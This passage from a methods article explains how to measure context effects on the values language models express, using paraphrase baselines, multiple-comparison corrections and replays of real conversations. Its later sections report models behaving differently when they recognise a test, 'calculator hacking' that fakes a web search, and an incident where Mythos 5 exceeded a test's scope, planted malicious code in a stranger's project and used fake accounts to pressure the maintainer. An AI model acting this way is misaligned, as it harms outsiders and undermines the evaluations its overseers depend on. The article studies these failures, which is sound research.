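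Signed changes don't have this bias, and they also simplify the comparison:

(partner − original) − (paraphrase − original) = partner − paraphrase.

The original prompt cancels out, so the paraphrase is just another way of writing the flatmate prompt. This suggests a better design, in which researchers write several versions of the flatmate prompt and several of the partner prompt, then compare the two averages. Suppose one base prompt gives these invented rates of healthy boundaries:

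| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate | 5% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Partner | 45% | 20% | 55% | 40% |

The average effect is 20 points, but a study that used one wording for each relationship could have found anything from −10 to +50. If every flatmate wording had given about 20% and every partner wording about 40%, readers could be much more confident that the relationship made the difference. The wordings should vary as real messages do, for example by using "husband", "girlfriend" and "the man I'm seeing" as well as "partner".

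Averaging over more wordings can't remove a difference that all of them share. If the user sounds more upset in every prompt about a partner, the average will include the effect of sounding upset. Researchers would then have to vary emotional tone separately, as in a factorial design, or count it as part of what they mean by a relationship problem.

### Rewriting a prompt twice

Language models can write these versions quickly, but they tend to make other changes too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score responses and help train language models. It used GPT-4o to rewrite responses with one attribute changed, such as whether a film review was positive or negative. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well, so comparing an original with its rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling.

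They solve this by rewriting each text twice, first changing a negative review into a positive one, then changing that rewrite back into a negative one. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them removes the effect of correcting the spelling. For a hurried, misspelled message about a flatmate, researchers would compare a tidy version about a partner with a tidy version about a flatmate, and leave out the original.

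Reber and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect under two main assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must add to the outcome without changing the effect of the attribute itself. Either assumption could fail for expressed values. The model that rewrites the prompts might add more emotion when it changes a flatmate to a partner than it removes when it changes a partner to a flatmate. And if the model being tested brings up healthy boundaries with partners mainly when the user writes in distress, a rewrite that tidies up the message could remove some of that distress and weaken the effect researchers want to measure.

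### Reusing the same random draws

A different set of methods, sometimes called *coupled sampling*, deals with randomness in the model's output. A common way to choose each token is to add a random number to the logarithm of every possible token's probability and pick the token with the highest total:

next token = the token with the largest value of (log probability + random number).

If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. Researchers can then reuse the same numbers for another version of the prompt. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at each step so they can regenerate the numbers later. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, work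 backwards from an existing text to random numbers that could have produced it.

Beckers's objection to explaining individual responses this way doesn't apply to average effects, because coupling changes only which flatmate response is paired with which partner response, not the distribution of responses to each prompt.

Coupling can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate an average effect. If a model expresses healthy boundaries in 10% of flatmate runs and 40% of partner runs, the difference between two independent runs has a variance of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. In the ideal case for coupling, every random draw that leads the model to express healthy boundaries for a flatmate also does so for a partner. The difference is then 1 in 30% of pairs and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.21. Researchers would therefore need 36% fewer runs for the same precision.

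Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* by comparing different models on the same questions. Coupling reduced the number of samples needed by 40% for two small Llama models answering computer science questions, and by up to 75% for very similar models. It made essentially no difference for very different models. They did not test prompt edits, but a small edit, like a switch between very similar models, should leave most token probabilities nearly unchanged. The reduction may be smaller for long advice, because once two responses differ by a word, each later token depends on different text. The method also requires access to next-token probabilities, which most outsiders who study models such as Claude don't have.

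Coupling controls for random variation in the output, but it doesn't account for unintended differences between the prompts. If the partner prompt is also longer or more emotional, coupled runs will measure the combined effect of these changes more precisely without showing how much each one contributes. Coupling will also make the effects of minor wording changes, such as replacing "somewhat" with "fairly", easier to detect, so an experiment that uses it still needs a paraphrase baseline.

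## How many of the reported differences could be chance?

Huang and colleagues looked for associations among 3,307 values. If none of those values were related to a given task, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still produce about 165 significant results.

A difference is significant at the 5% level when its *p-value* is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if chance were the only cause. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the expected number of false positives as the number of tests times 0.05, which is three for 60 tests. If the 60 tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

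Researchers who run many tests can limit either of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. For example, five false positives among 100 significant values would be acceptable to a researcher who wanted a 5% false discovery rate, but not to one who wanted no false positives at all.

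### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *Bonferroni correction* controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by m, the number of tests. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of k × 0.05 / m. The researcher finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that result, and every result with a smaller p-value, as significant.

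Suppose an experiment compares flatmate and partner prompts on ten values, with these invented results:

| Rank | Value | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy boundaries | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Mutual respect | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Empathy | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Privacy | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Fairness | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
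| 6–10 | Five others | above 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, the differences for five values are significant. Only the difference for healthy boundaries remains significant under Bonferroni, while the four with the smallest p-values remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. The difference for empathy is one of those four even though its p-value is slightly over its threshold, because privacy, which has a larger p-value, is within its own threshold.

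*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. Here it would add mutual respect to the significant results, since its p-value of 0.0053 is below the second threshold of 0.0056.

Holm and Bonferroni often give similar results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that in simulated yes-or-no evaluation data, Bonferroni had a 21.0% chance of detecting a true effect, Holm 21.9% and Benjamini–Hochberg 26.0%. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tried several audit methods on data with planted effects and also found almost no difference between Holm and Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg detected more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its findings were real. That should not happen with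 a procedure that limits false discoveries to 5%, so the p-values it used may have been too small.

### Where the cut-off of 4.33 comes from

Huang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, with a critical value of 4.33 "as there are 3307 values". This value is correct, because dividing 0.05 by 3,307 gives about 0.000015, which is the probability that a normally distributed residual is further than 4.33 from zero in either direction.

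This corrects for all the values within one task, but the researchers examined many tasks. They sorted them into 30 top-level groups, 458 second-level groups and 6,745 base-level tasks. With a cut-off of 4.33 throughout, we should expect up to 1.5 false positives across the 30 top-level groups and up to 23 across the 458 second-level ones. Correcting for every cell in a table requires a higher cut-off:

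| What the correction covers | Number of tests | Cut-off for the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's values within one task | 3,307 | 4.33 |
| Claude's values × 7 response types | 23,149 | 4.7 |
| Claude's values × 30 top-level tasks | 99,210 | 5.0 |
| Claude's values × 458 second-level tasks | 1.5 million | 5.5 |
| Claude's values × 2,483 user values | 8.2 million | 5.8 |
| Claude's values × 6,745 base-level tasks | 22.3 million | 6.0 |

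For response types, the researchers do seem to have corrected across the whole table. They required a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ for Claude's values, which is 0.05 / (3,307 × 7), and below 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ for users' values, which is 0.05 / (2,483 × 7). A residual of 4.43 for "ethical integrity" was therefore not significant in that table, although it would have been in the analysis of tasks.

The headline residuals of 20.73 for creative collaboration, 24.55 for historical accuracy and 271.38 for efficiency exceed every version of the cut-off. How one counts the tests matters only for associations with residuals between about 4.3 and 6.

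Rare values are a bigger concern, because the cut-offs assume that residuals follow a normal distribution, and for small counts they don't. Suppose a value would appear in a task 0.2 times on average by chance, but it appears three times. The residual is about 6.3, which passes every cut-off in the table. Yet three or more occurrences would happen by chance about once in 870 tries, and the study has thousands of rare values. Clio's minimum size probably removes many of these cells. For any that remain, it would be safer to use an exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts.

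### What no correction can repair

A correction for multiple comparisons deals only with chance. It can't remove an association that comes from differences between users or from labelling errors. For example, it wouldn't remove the residual of about 11 that came entirely from the invented labeller's false alarms.

Even after a correction, trivial differences can be statistically significant in a large sample. Suppose Claude expresses a value in 20.0% of conversations generally and 21.1% of those about one task, and the task makes up a tenth of the 308,210 subjective conversations. The difference is about 4.6 standard errors, so it passes the 4.33 cut-off, but few readers would say the task changes Claude's values in any important way. *Compared to What?* likewise calls the 0.7-point rise in flipped answers after gender swaps in biographies "significant but practically negligible".

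Researchers should therefore report the size of each difference with a confidence interval. Suppose Claude expresses healthy boundaries in 6% of 2,000 conversations about relationships and 1% of 300,000 others. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 6.0. The interval shows that the difference is above zero but not very large, which a residual would not show.

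Intervals also need correcting if researchers calculate thousands of them and highlight the most striking. Bonferroni makes this easy, since the interval extends 4.33 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. In the example, it would run from 2.7 to 7.3 points. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends the method largely on these grounds. It concedes that Holm and a related method detect meaningfully more effects, but argues that neither can match Bonferroni at producing valid intervals for every measure at once.

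### A thousand runs of ten prompts

All these calculations depend on the right standard error, and the usual formulas for it assume independent observations. Repeated runs of one prompt are independent draws from the model, but they aren't independent evidence about prompts in general. Treating them as such evidence is called *pseudoreplication*.

Suppose researchers write ten base prompts and run the flatmate and partner versions of each 100 times. Overall, the model expresses healthy boundaries in 20% of the flatmate runs and 30% of the partner runs. But "partner" raises the rate by 30 percentage points in five of the prompts and lowers it by 10 in the other five.

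| | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2,000 runs counted separately | 1.9 points | 6 to 14 points | 0.0000002 |
| One difference for each of the 10 prompts | 6.7 points | −5 to 25 points | 0.17 |

Both rows use the same data. The tiny p-value is a fair way to judge whether these ten prompts would show a difference again if somebody reran them, but not whether the word "partner" tends to raise the rate in prompts of this kind.

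When groups differ in size, or the analysis is more complicated than a single average, researchers can use *clustered standard errors*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for an average score:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ).

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scores and s̄ is their average. The sum runs over every pair of different scores from the same cluster, such as two runs of one prompt, and counts each pair in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error is adequate. With as few as ten clusters, the corrected standard error is still somewhat too small.

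The correction can be large. Miller applied it to Anthropic models' scores on three existing tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On a test that translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one, and on another reading test only 1.10 times. Another method is to resample whole clusters, rather than single answers, many times and see how much the result varies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for this.

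In the experiment with writing tasks, Trhlik and colleagues gave each model 126,000 prompts about countries, but all of them were repeats and variations of the same six questions. The results show very clearly how a model answers those six questions, but not how it would answer others.

Values in the logs are also clustered by conversation. With about four values per conversation, a single reply about a partner might add one each to the counts for healthy boundaries, mutual respect, empathy and open communication. This has little effect on the test for any one value, because each conversation normally adds at most one to that value's count. But the residuals for the four values will tend to rise and fall together, so a list of five values associated with relationship advice is weaker evidence than five independent findings.

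Repeat users matter more for the individual tests, and an earlier calculation showed how they could bring a residual of 7 below the cut-off. The headline results are much less sensitive to repeat users. If any two conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, as in that calculation, every user would need about 67 conversations in the eight-day sample to bring even the residual for creative collaboration, 20.73, below the stricter cut-off of 5.5.

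### Strict and lenient corrections

The two main experiments discussed earlier handled multiple comparisons differently. Trhlik and colleagues compared the ranks of 50 outcomes across ten pairs of contexts in five models, which gave 2,500 comparisons. After they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 21.9% of these, or about 548, were significant. At a 5% false discovery rate, we should expect at most about 27 of those to be false. Without a correction, we would expect 125 false positives if context had no effect.

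The 5% false discovery rate applies to the comparisons, not to other figures calculated from them. For example, the study also reports that 152 of the 250 combinations of model and outcome (60.8%) changed rank between at least one pair of contexts. This figure counts a combination as changed after a single significant result. In the worst case, the 27 false comparisons would all fall on different combinations that had no true change, and 18% of the 152 would be false.

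For their main test on countries, the researchers used a 5% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found 111 significant differences in 300 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 15. The overall conclusion that context matters is therefore well supported, but we can't tell which of the 111 differences are due to chance, so a claim about one model, one question and one pair of contexts needs more evidence.

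*Compared to What?* was stricter. It divided its 120 tests into ten groups of 12, one for each combination of model and measure, and applied a Bonferroni correction within each group, so a p-value had to be below about 0.004 to count as significant. It found five significant results. At that threshold, chance alone would produce at most 0.5 false positives on average across the 120 tests, compared with six without the correction.

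A strict correction makes positive findings more credible, but not negative ones. When the cut-off moves from 5% to 0.4%, a true effect must be about 40% larger to have the same 80% chance of detection. The correction in *Compared to What?* therefore made its null results for gender more likely. Confidence intervals would be more informative because they would show how large an effect the study could have missed.

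Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for mapping which values vary with which contexts, where a few false positives are tolerable. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) gives this reason for using it. The study tested 25 combinations of human and AI personality traits for each outcome to describe a pattern, not to rule out every false positive. It reports both raw and corrected p-values, so readers can apply a different standard. Bonferroni or Holm is more suitable if a company would change its model because of one specific result.

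The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report, whatever method they use. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ranking the models highlights the eight gaps between neighbours, but it implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. By a rough calculation, all three would have been significant without the correction.

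### Why the top results tend to shrink

If researchers report only the associations that pass a demanding test, they will overestimate the size of real ones on average. Suppose a value and a task would occur together ten times by chance, and a true association doubles this to 20. The observed count varies around 20 but must reach 24 to pass the 4.33 cut-off. That happens only about one time in five, and the average count is then about 26. The published count would be about 2.6 times the number expected by chance, when the true association only doubles it.

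The problem is worst for rare values, because chance accounts for a large part of their counts. Huang and colleagues' charts of response types show odds ratios only for associations that remained significant after Bonferroni correction, and only for the values most and least associated with each type. The odds ratio of 490 for responsible gambling met both criteria, so a new sample would probably give a lower one.

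Chance is likely to account for a smaller share of very strong results. If all 3,307 residuals were pure noise, the largest would be about 3.5 on average. The residual for historical accuracy is 24.55, so subtracting 3.5 would still leave about 21.

### Deciding what to test

Researchers can also run many comparisons without noticing. Someone who wants to know whether relationship advice elicits healthy boundaries might try three comparison topics, four wordings of the prompt and two labeller models, which makes 24 possible analyses. If context had no effect and the analyses were independent, the probability that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 71%. Real analyses of similar data overlap, so the true probability would be lower, but still well above 5%. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a researcher who finds nothing in one analysis may sincerely conclude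 that the wording was unnatural and try another.

Language models make such searches much faster. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one model proposes and tests patterns in another model's behaviour, such as how often it draws an orange cat when asked for a cat in a kitchen. Existing search methods had false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95, meaning that 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false.

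As a first remedy, the researchers used half of the available queries to find patterns and the other half to test those patterns on new responses. After a formal correction, the false discovery rate fell to around 10%, their target. However, they also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries.

Madras and colleagues use a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the tests depend on one another. The ordinary procedure doesn't guarantee this, which matters because expressed values often occur together. The variant replaces p-values with *e-values*, which measure evidence on a scale where chance alone gives an average of at most 1. Researchers can multiply e-values from successive batches of responses to combine their evidence. At a 10% false discovery rate with 20 hypotheses, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, while five discoveries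 need at least 40 each. Madras and colleagues also developed a method, DISCO, that doesn't require researchers to fix the number of hypotheses in advance, and it found more true patterns at the same guaranteed error rate.

Held-out data would work for logs too. Analysts could search one half of the users for associations and test the 20 most interesting in the other half. With only 20 tests, the cut-off for the residual falls from 4.33 to about 3.0, and the search does not exaggerate the estimates from the second half. Splitting by user prevents one person's habits from appearing in both halves and creating a false confirmation. But both halves have the same confounders and labelling errors, so the split protects only against chance and selective searching.

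In an experiment, researchers can *preregister* their plan by publishing it before they collect the data. For the flatmate and partner prompts, the plan would list the values to test, the prompts and their wordings, the model version, the number of runs, the labeller and the correction. Researchers can still run other analyses afterwards, as long as they say which results came from the plan. The study of personality pairing has a table that marks each analysis as preregistered or exploratory.

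Preregistration is harder for logs because analysts have often seen the data, or an earlier study of similar data, before they form a hypothesis. A company can avoid this problem by registering a prediction about conversations that haven't happened yet. For instance, Anthropic could publish the associations it found in one month's conversations and the sizes it expects for them in the next month, then check those predictions against the new data.

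## Do experimental effects hold in real conversations, and how can logs help?

A careful experiment might show that changing "flatmate" to "partner" makes a model 20 percentage points more likely to express healthy boundaries across 100 prompts written for the experiment. The result applies to real conversations only if people send prompts like those, or if the effect is about the same in the prompts they do send.

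### How written prompts differ from real ones

Many experiments make the model pick from a list of answers, which users seldom ask it to do. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4 in two forms. In the survey form of one question, Claude had to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10 and reply with only the number. In the advice form, a parent wrote that their 19-year-old son had just come out as gay and that the family disagreed about how to respond. Advice to the parent can express values that the rating can't, such as patience, honesty or respect for tradition, so a change to the prompt might alter the values in the advice without changing the rating.

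Pourdavood got a similar result by beginning the advice prompts with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries. The country did not measurably change the position that Claude's advice implied, but it did affect the framing. Anthropic's finding that Claude leans towards warmth in Hindi and rigour in Russian is consistent with this, because warmth is closer to framing than to a position on an issue. A country's name in an English message is also a weaker signal than a whole conversation in another language.

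Most prompt experiments stop after one reply. In real use, a person may describe a quarrel over ten messages, and the model's earlier replies become part of its next input. Experiments that combine features at random also give weight to combinations that rarely occur, such as a message written like a business letter by someone who has just caught their partner reading their texts.

A test in one setting can also be taken as a measure of a general tendency. In 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude left to talk to each other often drifted into spiritual themes, a pattern it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, and it has repeated the test on later models. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, found this behaviour in 5% of paired conversations with Opus 4.5 but in 98% of monologues by a single copy of the same model. The paired test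 alone would have suggested that the tendency had almost gone. The monologue figure fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, though other monologue prompts, such as one that offered a menu of topics, could still bring the behaviour out.

This is one person's retest, and the percentages depend on what counts as spiritual behaviour, but a slightly different definition could not explain a gap between 5% and 98%. Neither figure estimates how often users encounter spiritual language, since people seldom leave Claude to talk to itself.

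### When a model recognizes a test

Written prompts may also look like tests, and a model may respond differently if it recognizes one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from ordinary use by showing it full transcripts and asking it to classify each one. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Some of the 5.38% weren't really mistakes, because those users were informally testing the model.

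A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 1.2% of runs in one group of these tests and 26.8% in another, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. These figures probably underestimate how often the model noticed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

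According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, including tests of its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested.

Comparing two versions of a prompt removes this problem only if recognizing the test affects the model's responses to both equally. Suppose a model expresses healthy boundaries in 10% of runs about a flatmate and 40% of runs about a partner when it takes the user to be real. If it becomes more careful when it suspects a test, the rates might rise to 40% and 50%. The measured effect would then be 10 points instead of 30, even though the two prompts differ only in the relationship.

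*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether a model suspects it is being tested because of the task or because of an unrealistic setting. The researchers recreate an ordinary session in the test's simulated setting. If the model takes even that session for a test, the setting is at fault. In the running example, a complaint about a flatmate is an ordinary task, so the model is more likely to become suspicious because the setting has no system prompt, no history and no typing errors.

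### Weighting effects by real traffic

Even if the model treats every prompt as genuine, the average effect depends on which prompts the researchers wrote. To estimate the average effect in real use, they can sort conversations into kinds, measure the effect within each kind, and weight it by how common that kind is:

effect in use = Σ_c w_c τ_c.

Here τ_c is the effect in conversations of kind c, and w_c is that kind's share of real traffic, with all shares adding up to 1. In this invented example, the effect is the change in how often the model expresses healthy boundaries when the prompt describes a partner instead of a flatmate.

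| What the other person does | Effect of "partner" (τ_c) | Share of written prompts | Share of real requests (w_c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's messages | +40 points | 25% | 5% |
| Objects to the user's friends | +30 points | 25% | 10% |
| Borrows money | +6 points | 25% | 25% |
| Leaves the housework | 0 points | 25% | 60% |

With equal weights, the average effect is (40 + 30 + 6 + 0) / 4 = 19 points. With traffic weights, it is 0.05 × 40 + 0.10 × 30 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.60 × 0 = 6.5 points. Researchers who look for dramatic examples tend to write too many prompts like those in the first two rows, which makes the effect look larger than it is in real conversations.

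The weights also affect how researchers should allocate their runs. If each of the four effects has a standard error of 4 points, the equally weighted average has a standard error of 2.0 points and the traffic-weighted average has one of 2.6. The traffic-weighted average is less precise because it relies heavily on the housework prompts, so researchers should write more of those.

The average effect also depends on which requests count as "real traffic". The shares in the table cover requests about both flatmates and partners. If the question is how Claude's answers to people asking about partners would have differed had they written about flatmates, the weights should be the shares among requests about partners only. If these were 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%, the average effect would be 11.5 points.

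Weighting can't make up for kinds of conversation that the experiment left out. If the four rows covered only 80% of requests, the missing 20% could add or subtract as much as 20 points. Weighting also assumes that, within each kind, the average effect is the same in prompts written for the experiment as in real ones. That assumption would fail if, for example, real complaints about housework came mostly from people close to breaking up and the experiment's complaints didn't.

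OpenAI similarly argues that tests of models that work alone for long periods should match the mix and length of real tasks. It built some tests from incidents in which a model had misbehaved, and found that improving a model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can use real prompts instead of writing their own. In a *replay*, they run a model again on a recorded conversation, either unchanged or with one feature edited. For example, they can change "partner" to "flatmate" in a sample of real messages and leave everything else, including spelling mistakes and digressions, as the users wrote it. A random sample contains each kind of conversation roughly in proportion to how common it is, so researchers can average the results without reweighting them.

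An early example is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which varied users' names to see whether ChatGPT's responses changed. Names are easy to edit because replacing one usually leaves the rest of the request intact.

Williams and colleagues have since used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, changing the model instead of the prompt. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had a model that OpenAI was about to release write the next reply. They then counted various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to predict how common each would be after release.

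These replays looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. Rates on three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for tests made from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays didn't predict rates significantly better than assuming no change from the previous model.

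The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

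Researchers who edit prompts should therefore compare each edited replay with an unedited replay rather than with the logged reply. For example, Claude might express healthy boundaries in 24% of logged replies about partners, but in only 18% when researchers rerun the same messages in their own software. If changing the partners to flatmates lowers the rate to 12%, the effect of the relationship is 6 points. Comparing the edited replays with the logged replies would give 12 points, but 6 of those would come from the change in software.

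Replays could also help researchers study Anthropic's finding that the values Claude expresses vary with the language, which Anthropic can't yet explain. Researchers could translate real Hindi requests into Russian and rerun both versions to at least see how much of the difference remains when the request is the same. Translation changes politeness and tone as well as language, so they would also need a baseline, such as Hindi requests translated into Russian and back.

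Developers also use real conversations less directly. Anthropic tests new models on personal guidance, including relationship advice, with conversations that users have shared through its feedback button. People probably share unusually good or bad conversations, so these are demanding tests but don't represent typical traffic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes LURE, a method that replays a real session of work with an AI agent and adds a test prompt at the end. Researchers could use it to add a question about a partner or a flatmate to the end of a real conversation on another subject. This would give the model a realistic history while letting them control the final question.

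### An incident replayed with edits

Replays can also help explain a single event. In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

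In the log, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so perhaps it attacked them because it took them to be part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by changing the information the model had. During long tasks, the software periodically has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model, with no internet access, simulated the results of its actions.

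| Summary given to Mythos 5 | Runs in which it continued the attack |
|---|---|
| 16 pieces of information about the maintainer | 25 of 25 |
| The same, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | 3 of 25 |

The information alone did not change the attack rate, but the explicit instruction changed it greatly. Even with only 25 runs of each, chance can't explain the gap. The mistaken belief in "personas" is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the attack. It may still have mattered earlier, which the replays couldn't test because they began after the model had settled on its plan. The researchers also replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones in every version of the summary, so no replay was an exact copy of the original run.

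In separate runs, they also asked the model directly about the situation. When the summary contained about four pieces of information, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So the edits greatly changed the model's answers but did not change its actions. The same could be true of advice. If researchers asked Claude whether healthy boundaries matter more with a partner than with a flatmate, its answer wouldn't show how often it brings up boundaries when someone describes a quarrel.

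To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. Among the newer Claude models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 0%. The researchers designed these scenarios to test for such attacks, so the percentages don't show how often attacks would happen in ordinary use.

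Test awareness also makes the models hard to compare. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the model identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer Claude models suspected a test much more often, which may partly explain their good behavior. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, and this belief could have made it more willing to attack. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from their main analysis of the incident replays because of such suspicions.

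### When the user's next message no longer fits

Replaying a long conversation with a detail changed is harder than replaying a single message, because the user's later messages respond to what Claude originally said. Suppose a user writes that their partner reads their messages, and Claude suggests talking about it. The user replies, "I tried that and he got angry." If the researchers change the partner to a flatmate and replay the conversation, Claude might suggest putting a passcode on the phone. The recorded reply would then make no sense, and nobody knows what the user would have written instead.

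One solution is to keep the recorded conversation up to the user's last message, edit that message, and generate only the next reply. Williams and colleagues also regenerated one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their predictions. That finding may not apply here, because they were predicting how often certain misbehaviour would occur, and the effect of a context feature may build up over a conversation.

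Editing only the last message works well for a feature confined to that message, such as a sudden change of tone, but less well for a relationship the user has mentioned throughout. If the user writes "my boyfriend" in the earlier messages and the last one is edited to "my flatmate", the conversation is inconsistent. Changing every mention fixes this, but Claude's earlier replies still contain advice it wrote for a couple.

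Those earlier replies are also part of how the feature works. In this invented example, writing about a partner instead of a flatmate has two effects:

- It makes Claude's first reply 30 points more likely to mention healthy boundaries.
- It makes the second reply 10 points more likely to mention them, even if the first reply is the same.

A mention in the first reply also makes a mention in the second 20 percentage points more likely. Researchers who keep the first reply fixed and regenerate the second will find an effect of 10 points. If the conversation had been about a partner from the start, the effect on the second reply would have been 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16 points.

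To measure the full 16 points, researchers need a user who can respond to the new first reply, usually a language model playing the part. This simulated user may be more patient, more articulate or easier to persuade than a real one. Researchers can check this by simulating some conversations without any edit and comparing them with the real ones. Users pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations in Anthropic's guidance study, so simulated users who almost never pushed back would probably be unrealistic.

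Williams and colleagues ran a similar check on simulated tools, such as the responses a coding agent gets when it runs a command. They showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, the model picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code, and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulating people is probably harder, because there is no record of how a particular user would have reacted to different advice.

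For the running example, the cleanest replay uses only the user's first message and the model's first reply. There are no earlier turns that the message could contradict, and there is no simulated user to distort the result. Researchers can then simulate longer conversations to see whether the effect grows or fades, and report those results separately.

### A protocol for the healthy boundaries claim

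Logs and experiments can be combined to test one precise claim about people who ask Claude.ai for advice about someone they live with. The claim is that writing about a romantic partner instead of a flatmate makes Claude's first reply more likely to express healthy boundaries, by at least three percentage points on average. The researchers choose this threshold in advance as the smallest effect they would care about. They also fix the model version, define what counts as expressing the value, and check the labeller against human labels separately for each relationship. Then they randomly divide the users, rather than individual conversations, into an exploration half and a held-out half. The numbers below are invented.

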